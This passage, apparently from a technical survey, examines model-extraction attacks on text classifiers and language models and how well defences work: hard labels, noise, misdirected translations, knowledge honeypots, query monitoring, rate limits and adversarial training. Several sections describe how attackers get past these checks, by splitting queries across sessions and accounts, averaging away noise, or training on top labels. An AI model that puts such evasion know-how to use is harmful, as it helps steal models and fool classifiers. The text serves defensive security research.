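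Wang and colleagues saw the 26-point fall on these victims when they replaced their own surrogate with another emotion classifier. That classifier was trained on the same public dataset as the victims, so it should have been a good surrogate. The clusters, which give the attack a distant target, may matter more than the victim's answers. Clustering the same 50 texts without the victim's labels would have tested this.

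### Why the rates cannot be ranked

All of these surrogates were trained without the victim's probabilities, using only hard labels, ordered lists or written answers, and their adversarial texts sometimes fooled the victim. However, the published success rates measure different events. A detector has only two labels, so any change from "machine" to "human" counts as a success. In search ranking, a passage has to climb about 900 places to enter the top 100. For question answering, the reported 11% is an increase over another attack, and for classifiers with several labels, a partial change counts as a partial success. The attacks also differed in how much text they changed and how many attempts they allowed.

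A high success rate does not by itself show that imitation helped. Attacks crafted on the copy of CheckGPT succeeded 100% of the time, but so did those crafted on the independent surrogate. Only 10.2% of the passages crafted on the copy of MiniLM reached the top 50, but this was four times the rate for passages crafted on a ranker that had not been trained to imitate MiniLM.

One likely reason for this contrast is that some victims' outputs add more than others to what an attacker could learn elsewhere. An accurate detector returns almost the same labels as those in the public training data. But good rankers often disagree about which passages belong in the top ten, so a victim's lists contain information that human relevance labels do not.

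## Experiments on defences

The owner of a text classifier can try to make copies of it less accurate, to make adversarial text crafted on a copy transfer less often, or to make the classifier robust to altered text from any source. A defence may achieve one of these aims without the others, because an inaccurate copy can still be useful to an attacker if it shares the victim's weaknesses.

Changing the victim's outputs can remove only the part of the transfer that comes from imitation. Once $T_{\text{im}}$ has fallen to $T_{\text{ind}}$, the attacker can get the same transfer from an independent surrogate. Making the victim more robust also lowers $T_{\text{ind}}$ and $T_{\text{rand}}$.

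### Hard labels, smoothing and noise

He and colleagues tested two ways of changing the victim's output, and measured both the copy's accuracy and how often its typos fooled the victim. The first uses a temperature $\tau$, which turns the victim's probability $v_k$ for class $k$ into

$$v_k^{(\tau)} = \frac{v_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j v_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the victim rates a review 0.96 positive and 0.04 negative. A temperature of 5 smooths this to 0.65 and 0.35, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens it to 0.998 and 0.002, and a temperature of 0 gives a hard label. None of these settings changes the top class. The other defence adds normally distributed noise to each probability, which can change the top class. The table gives transfer rates in percent for the gradient-guided typo attack with 1x queries.

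| Victim returns | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 48.6 | 35.5 | 47.5 | 64.9 |
| Hard labels | 40.2 | 21.6 | 33.0 | 51.4 |
| Sharper probabilities (temperature 0.5) | 50.9 | 20.6 | 33.1 | 61.5 |
| Smoother probabilities (temperature 5) | 58.7 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Noise of 0.05 | 55.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 | 64.0 |
| Noise of 0.20 | 49.7 | 25.4 | 35.4 | 52.2 |
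| Noise of 0.50 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 32.8 |

Hard labels lowered transfer by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the copies' accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 2.6 points. This difference makes sense if a copy can classify well by learning which side of the boundary each text lies on, while an attack works better with information about how far away the boundary is. Between a fifth and a half of the adversarial texts still fooled the victim. Without an independent surrogate for comparison, we can't tell whether hard labels removed most of the effect of imitation or only a little.

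Smoother probabilities raised transfer on all four datasets, although the 0.6-point rise on Yelp could easily be due to chance. Transfer likely rose because classifiers are often overconfident. If a victim gives its top class a probability of 0.9999, the differences among the other classes are too small to affect the copy's training much, and smoothing enlarges them. An attacker who knows the temperature can also reverse smoothing by raising each returned value to the power $\tau$ and rescaling. Sharpening can be reversed the same way if the victim returns enough decimal places. Sharpening worked as well as hard labels on Yelp and AG News, but He and colleagues' attacker did not try to reverse it.

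The weakest noise raised transfer on TP-US from 48.6% to 55.0%, even though it barely changes the probabilities. Variation between training runs, which shifted the transfer rate of one hate speech copy by ten points, may explain this. The 8-point fall for hard labels on TP-US is therefore uncertain too. The 13- to 15-point falls on the other three datasets are more convincing together than any one would be alone.

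Only the strongest noise greatly reduced transfer on every dataset, and it lowered the victim's accuracy more than the copy's. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, no noise | 85.5 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Victim, noise of 0.50 | 63.2 | 87.8 | 76.4 | 62.2 |
| Copy, no noise | 85.3 | 94.1 | 90.5 | 88.2 |
| Copy, noise of 0.50 | 82.7 | 92.5 | 89.0 | 81.8 |

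He and colleagues were surprised that the copies beat the noisy victims. The soft-label loss offers an explanation. It is linear in the victim's probabilities, so noise $\epsilon_k$ that averages to zero leaves the average loss unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k (v_k + \epsilon_k)\log s_k\Big] = -\sum_k v_k \log s_k.$$

Over thousands of texts, the errors largely cancel and the copy learns something close to the original probabilities. A customer who sends one text gets one noisy answer and has nothing to average. (The equation assumes that the victim doesn't clip or rescale the noisy values, which would introduce some bias.)

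Under heavy noise, users of the service would see a higher error rate than the reported transfer rate. On TP-US, the noisy victim mislabelled 36.8% of ordinary reviews, yet the transfer rate was only 28.3%, so He and colleagues seem to have either tested the adversarial texts on the victim without noise or left out texts that it already got wrong. To reduce errors on adversarial texts by 20 percentage points, the noise added 22 points of error on every customer's texts.

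### Noise that keeps the top label

A customer who uses only the predicted class loses nothing from noise that leaves this class on top. Whether it stays on top depends on the margin, which is the gap between the top class and its nearest rival. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, give the probability that noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ preserves the order of two classes separated by a gap $\Delta$:

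$$\Pr[\text{order kept}] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a news classifier gives an article 0.70 for business and 0.20 for its next choice, a gap of 0.50. Noise of 0.05 would almost never reverse the two. Noise of 0.20 would do so about 4% of the time, and noise of 0.50 about 24% of the time.

The formula also fits He and colleagues' results. If the Yelp victim is nearly certain of most reviews, the gap is close to 1 and noise of 0.50 should flip about 8% of its labels. That would lower its accuracy from 95.6% to about 88%, close to the measured 87.8%. With more classes, noise has more chances to lift another class above the top one, which helps to explain why the ten-class Blog victim lost 35 points of accuracy.

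Noise of 0.20 was a better compromise. It lowered the victims' accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.7 points, and it reduced transfer by 10 to 13 points on every dataset except TP-US. Hard labels did slightly better without changing any prediction, but they remove the probabilities, which some customers need. For example, a website may use them to set its own cut-off for flagging hateful posts.

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a defence that distorts an image classifier's probabilities deliberately instead of at random. Using a small model in place of the attacker's copy, the defence estimates whether raising each class's probability would make the copy worse, then shifts the output in the direction that harms the copy. The size of the shift depends on the margin for each image and is always small enough to keep the top class. Copies trained on the distorted probabilities lost 13.3 to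 29.6 points of accuracy on three datasets, while the victim lost none. Without the limit on the shift, the victim would have lost 22.2 to 32.9 points for the same damage to the copies.

Ullah and Khojasteh argue that a defence should lower the copy's accuracy more than the victim's, because otherwise the owner could achieve as much by deploying a worse model. The strongest noise that He et al. tested does not meet this standard. On TP-US, it lowered the copy's accuracy by 2.6 points and the victim's by 22.3.

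But an attacker can ignore the distorted probabilities and train on the top class alone. On two of the datasets, copies trained this way were 17.1 and 29.7 points more accurate than copies trained on the distorted output. The defence therefore protects the victim about as well as returning only hard labels would, while still giving customers distorted probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the accuracy of the copies, not adversarial transfer. If text classifiers behave similarly, attackers would do best to train on the top class, and transfer would stay near the 22% to 51% that He and colleagues measured with hard labels.

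### Misdirecting the copy's training

Wallace and colleagues used a related idea for translation, where the victim can choose among many acceptable answers. Let $g$ be the gradient that a copy would compute when trained on the victim's normal translation $y$ of a sentence $x$, and $\tilde g$ the gradient for an alternative $\tilde y$. The defence looks for a good translation with the smallest cosine

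$$\cos(g,\tilde g) = \frac{g^{\top}\tilde g}{\|g\|\,\|\tilde g\|}.$$

If the two gradients are 60 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.5. A training step of the same length then moves the copy only half as far in the intended direction, and the rest of the step goes sideways. For each sentence, the defence works as follows:

1. Produce the normal translation and 100 alternatives, using five different methods of generating text.
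2. Score each alternative by BLEU against the normal translation, and discard those below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
3. Compute the gradient for each remaining alternative. The owner can't see the attacker's model, so the calculation uses ten versions of a translation model saved at different stages of training.
4. Return the alternative whose gradient points farthest from that of the normal translation. If no alternative passes the threshold, or the angle is smaller than average, return the normal translation.

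One example is a German sentence meaning that other places in the country had similar rooms. The alternatives to "other places" include "other sites", which is harmless, and "another place", which wrongly makes the plural singular. A lower threshold allows larger departures of this kind and gives the defence more ways to misdirect the imitation model.

Wallace and colleagues then trained copies on the altered translations and ran the malicious nonsense attack on 400 sentences. They measured transfer, which most tests of extraction defences do not.

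| BLEU threshold | Copy's agreement with victim (BLEU) | Transfer rate | Share of excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% | |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% | 21% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% | 32% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% | 42% |

The last column shows where their estimate of "20–40%" comes from. They assumed that no such defence could prevent the 11.5% transfer between two independent models, which leaves an excess of $38 - 11.5 = 26.5$ points. A threshold of 90 removes 5.5 of these points, or 21%, and a threshold of 70 removes 11, or 42%.

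This estimate depends heavily on the baseline, which is probably too low for the reasons given earlier. If the true baseline were 20%, the excess would be 18 points and the defence would have removed 31% to 61% of it. The agreement scores also suggest that it is too low. At a threshold of 80 or 70, the copy agreed with the victim less than an independent model trained on all the victim's data did (62.1), but its attacks transferred far more than 11.5% of the time. Sampling error also matters, because with 400 sentences the fall from 38% to 32.5% is only about 1.6 standard errors, though the fall to 27% is more than three.

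The defence somewhat reduces translation quality. In one setting, the victim's BLEU score against human translations fell from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7, so the copy lost about twice as much. The added computation is probably a bigger drawback, since the owner must generate 100 alternatives for every sentence and compute gradients for those that pass the threshold. Much of this work can run in parallel, which limits the delay but not the total computation.

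The test also favoured the defence, because the copy had the same architecture as the victim and learned from the victim's training sentences. A copy with a different architecture might be less affected by the misleading gradients. The method does not apply directly to a classifier that returns hard labels, since a review has only one correct class and returning any other would be an error.

### Defences against copying language models

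Most recent work on extraction defences concerns large language models and usually measures the copy's quality. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compared ten defences, three of which alter the victim's answers to make them less useful for training. The victim was Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B, and each copy started from a smaller model of the same family and learned from 1,000 answers. Among the attacks, SeqKD trains the copy directly on answers to a fixed pool of questions, QEDKS generates questions from templates and earlier answers, and SODA trains the copy to prefer the victim's answers to its own. The table gives the copy's average accuracy on six tasks, in percent.

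| Copying method | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

The copy's accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points, and in two of the nine cases it rose slightly. ADS, the language-model method that Ullah and Khojasteh adapted for classifiers, worked only against QEDKS, where it also made the copy's wording less similar to the victim's.

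Four other defences in the benchmark try to identify stolen copies after they are made, three of them by hiding a statistical mark in the victim's answers. All four identified copies unreliably, and one generally gave copies lower scores than it gave unrelated models. Even a reliable test would not help against an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it to craft adversarial text. The benchmark measured accuracy, similarity of wording and detection, but not adversarial transfer.

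*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes a knowledge honeypot, which wastes the attacker's queries on obscure topics. The defence scores each session for signs of copying, such as long questions, words like "define" and a large number of queries. Once the score is high enough, the defence adds a sentence to each answer mentioning an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. Some copying programs choose their next question from the topics in the last answer, so they ask about the obscure topic, and the answer leads them to more obscure topics. The model's owner prepares a network of 1,500 such topics in advance.

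Dai and Dong tested this defence with 500 queries to GPT-4.1. On questions from medical exams, the copy's agreement with the victim fell from 62.3% to 54.1%, and across five sets of medical, financial and legal questions it fell by 6.2 percentage points on average. None of 8,242 ordinary questions triggered the defence. Against an attacker whose questions resembled ordinary ones and didn't depend on earlier answers, agreement fell by only 0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs.

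These experiments measured agreement on ordinary questions, not adversarial transfer, and earlier experiments showed that small differences in agreement predict transfer poorly. The honeypot also needs an answer long enough to contain a false lead, and a classifier that returns only "positive" or "negative" doesn't provide one.

### Query monitoring and rate limits

An owner can watch for suspicious queries and block or slow the account instead of changing the answers. Jagielski and colleagues divide extraction defences into those that limit the information in each answer and those that distinguish attackers from ordinary users. They point out that attacks whose queries don't depend on earlier answers can get past detectors that look for patterns. Limiting the information in each answer weakens such attacks. Their own method recovered a network's weights almost exactly and produced adversarial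 examples that transferred 100% of the time, but it fails against both kinds of defence.

The benchmark of language-model defences supports this point about ordinary-looking queries. It tested three detectors, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, on 20 batches of 50 queries from each attack. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of QEDKS's templated questions, while PRADA flagged none. When the attacker used a fixed pool of natural questions, no detector flagged more than one of the 20 batches. PRADA also wrongly flagged one of four batches of ordinary traffic, but four batches are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

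An attacker copying a text classifier is likely to use natural queries. To copy a sentiment classifier, for example, they can send ordinary reviews in any order, as a company analysing its customers' feedback would. A direct query attack sends hundreds of slight variations on the same text, which should be easier to notice. Monitoring may therefore push attackers from direct attacks towards imitation.

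Spreading queries across sessions weakens monitoring further. Dai and Dong's detector restarts with each session, so they tested an attacker who split 500 disguised queries across several sessions. The honeypot reduced agreement by 5.6 points in a single session, by 2.5 points with ten sessions, and by 1.1 points with 20, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 20 sessions, each had 25 queries, and the detector typically needed 22 to react.

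Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across all of an account's sessions, but an attacker may use many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats copying through multiple accounts as the modern form of the threat. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a campaign disclosed by Anthropic, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with its model Claude. That is an average of about 670 per account, which might not look unusual for a business customer.

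Copying a text classifier takes far fewer queries. The copies of hate speech detectors needed about 5,826 queries, or roughly 290 each from 20 accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account per day, a single account would need six days, but the 20 accounts would not be affected. Even a copy of TweetHate trained on 100 answers had some success, and no practical limit would stop an attacker from collecting that many. An attacker with an independent surrogate sends nothing to the victim until the altered text is ready.

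Rate limits are still useful against direct attacks. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, TextFooler could attack about three texts a day on Perspective. Limits also make copying a model on a large scale slower and more expensive, particularly if opening an account costs money or requires proof of identity.

In *Caliber*, Wang and colleagues note that heavy legitimate use can look much like copying, so owners who monitor accounts set their detectors cautiously to avoid blocking customers. They propose adding noise to a suspected account's scores instead of blocking it, which makes a false alarm less harmful. An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same text repeatedly and averaging the scores, but needs 100 queries to make the noise ten times smaller. The owner can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the scores for a given text.

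Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation covers recovering the scores for one text, while a copy learns from many texts at once. Their copies nevertheless got worse roughly in line with the noise, whereas He and colleagues' copies were 5 to 20 points more accurate than their noisy victims. This may be because Wang and colleagues add the noise before the model converts its scores to probabilities. Noise that averages to zero in the scores no longer does in the probabilities, so a copy can't remove it just by training on more texts. These experiments measured the copies' performance, so they don't show how much less often adversarial text would transfer.

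### Adversarial training

A victim that still gives the right answer on altered text is protected regardless of how the attacker made the changes. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on altered inputs along with their correct labels. Awad and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

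In adversarial training, an inner step finds the change $\delta$, up to size $\varepsilon$, that most increases the loss of the model $f_\theta$, and an outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that loss small. Under the linear theory, this should mainly reduce the size of the victim's gradient, which doesn't depend on the surrogate.

In adversarial training for text, developers generate the training examples by searching over word or letter changes. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training texts of two datasets, one of film reviews and one of sentence pairs. They took the altered texts that fooled BERT, added them to the training data with their original labels, and attacked the retrained model. It kept more of its accuracy under attack than the original model had, and TextFooler had to change a larger share of the words. They describe the experiment as preliminary. They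 used the same attack for training and testing, so the result doesn't show that the model would resist typos. Some of the added labels may also be wrong, since TextFooler sometimes changes a review's meaning.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers trained with various defences against word substitution. On news and long film reviews, the paper's own method had the highest accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial text. This suggests that robustness does not have to reduce accuracy on ordinary text, a clear advantage over heavy noise. But a classifier that resists direct attacks does not necessarily resist text crafted on an imitation model, and OpenAI's newer hate speech detector clearly improved only against some direct attacks.

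Experiments on images also suggest that robust models can help attackers. Awad and colleagues crafted adversarial images on eight surrogates and tested them on 16 larger victims, with half of each group adversarially trained. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on these images, so a lower figure means more attacks transferred.

| Surrogate | Standard victim | Adversarially trained victim |
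|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training raised a victim's accuracy by 15 points when the attacker used a standard surrogate, but lowered it by 13 points when the surrogate was adversarially trained too. Adversarially trained surrogates were also better at fooling standard victims. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models use. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feather texture and background. Many models recognize an ostrich by its body, so an attack on those features is more likely to transfer.

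This result is less alarming because the attack used changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, while the robust models had learned to resist changes of only up to 2. The robust models were also less accurate on unaltered images, classifying only 50% to 72% correctly, so not all of their errors in the table come from the attack. A test with changes of up to 2 levels might show a larger benefit for the victim.

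An imitation model need not be a robust surrogate, even if its victim is robust. A copy trained on the victim's answers to ordinary texts has not learned from altered ones, so it may be closer to the standard surrogates in the first row. An attacker could train the copy adversarially, but this might help less on text than on images. If a robust sentiment classifier relies on the words that carry a review's opinion, changing those words would often change the opinion itself, and the victim would be right to change its label.
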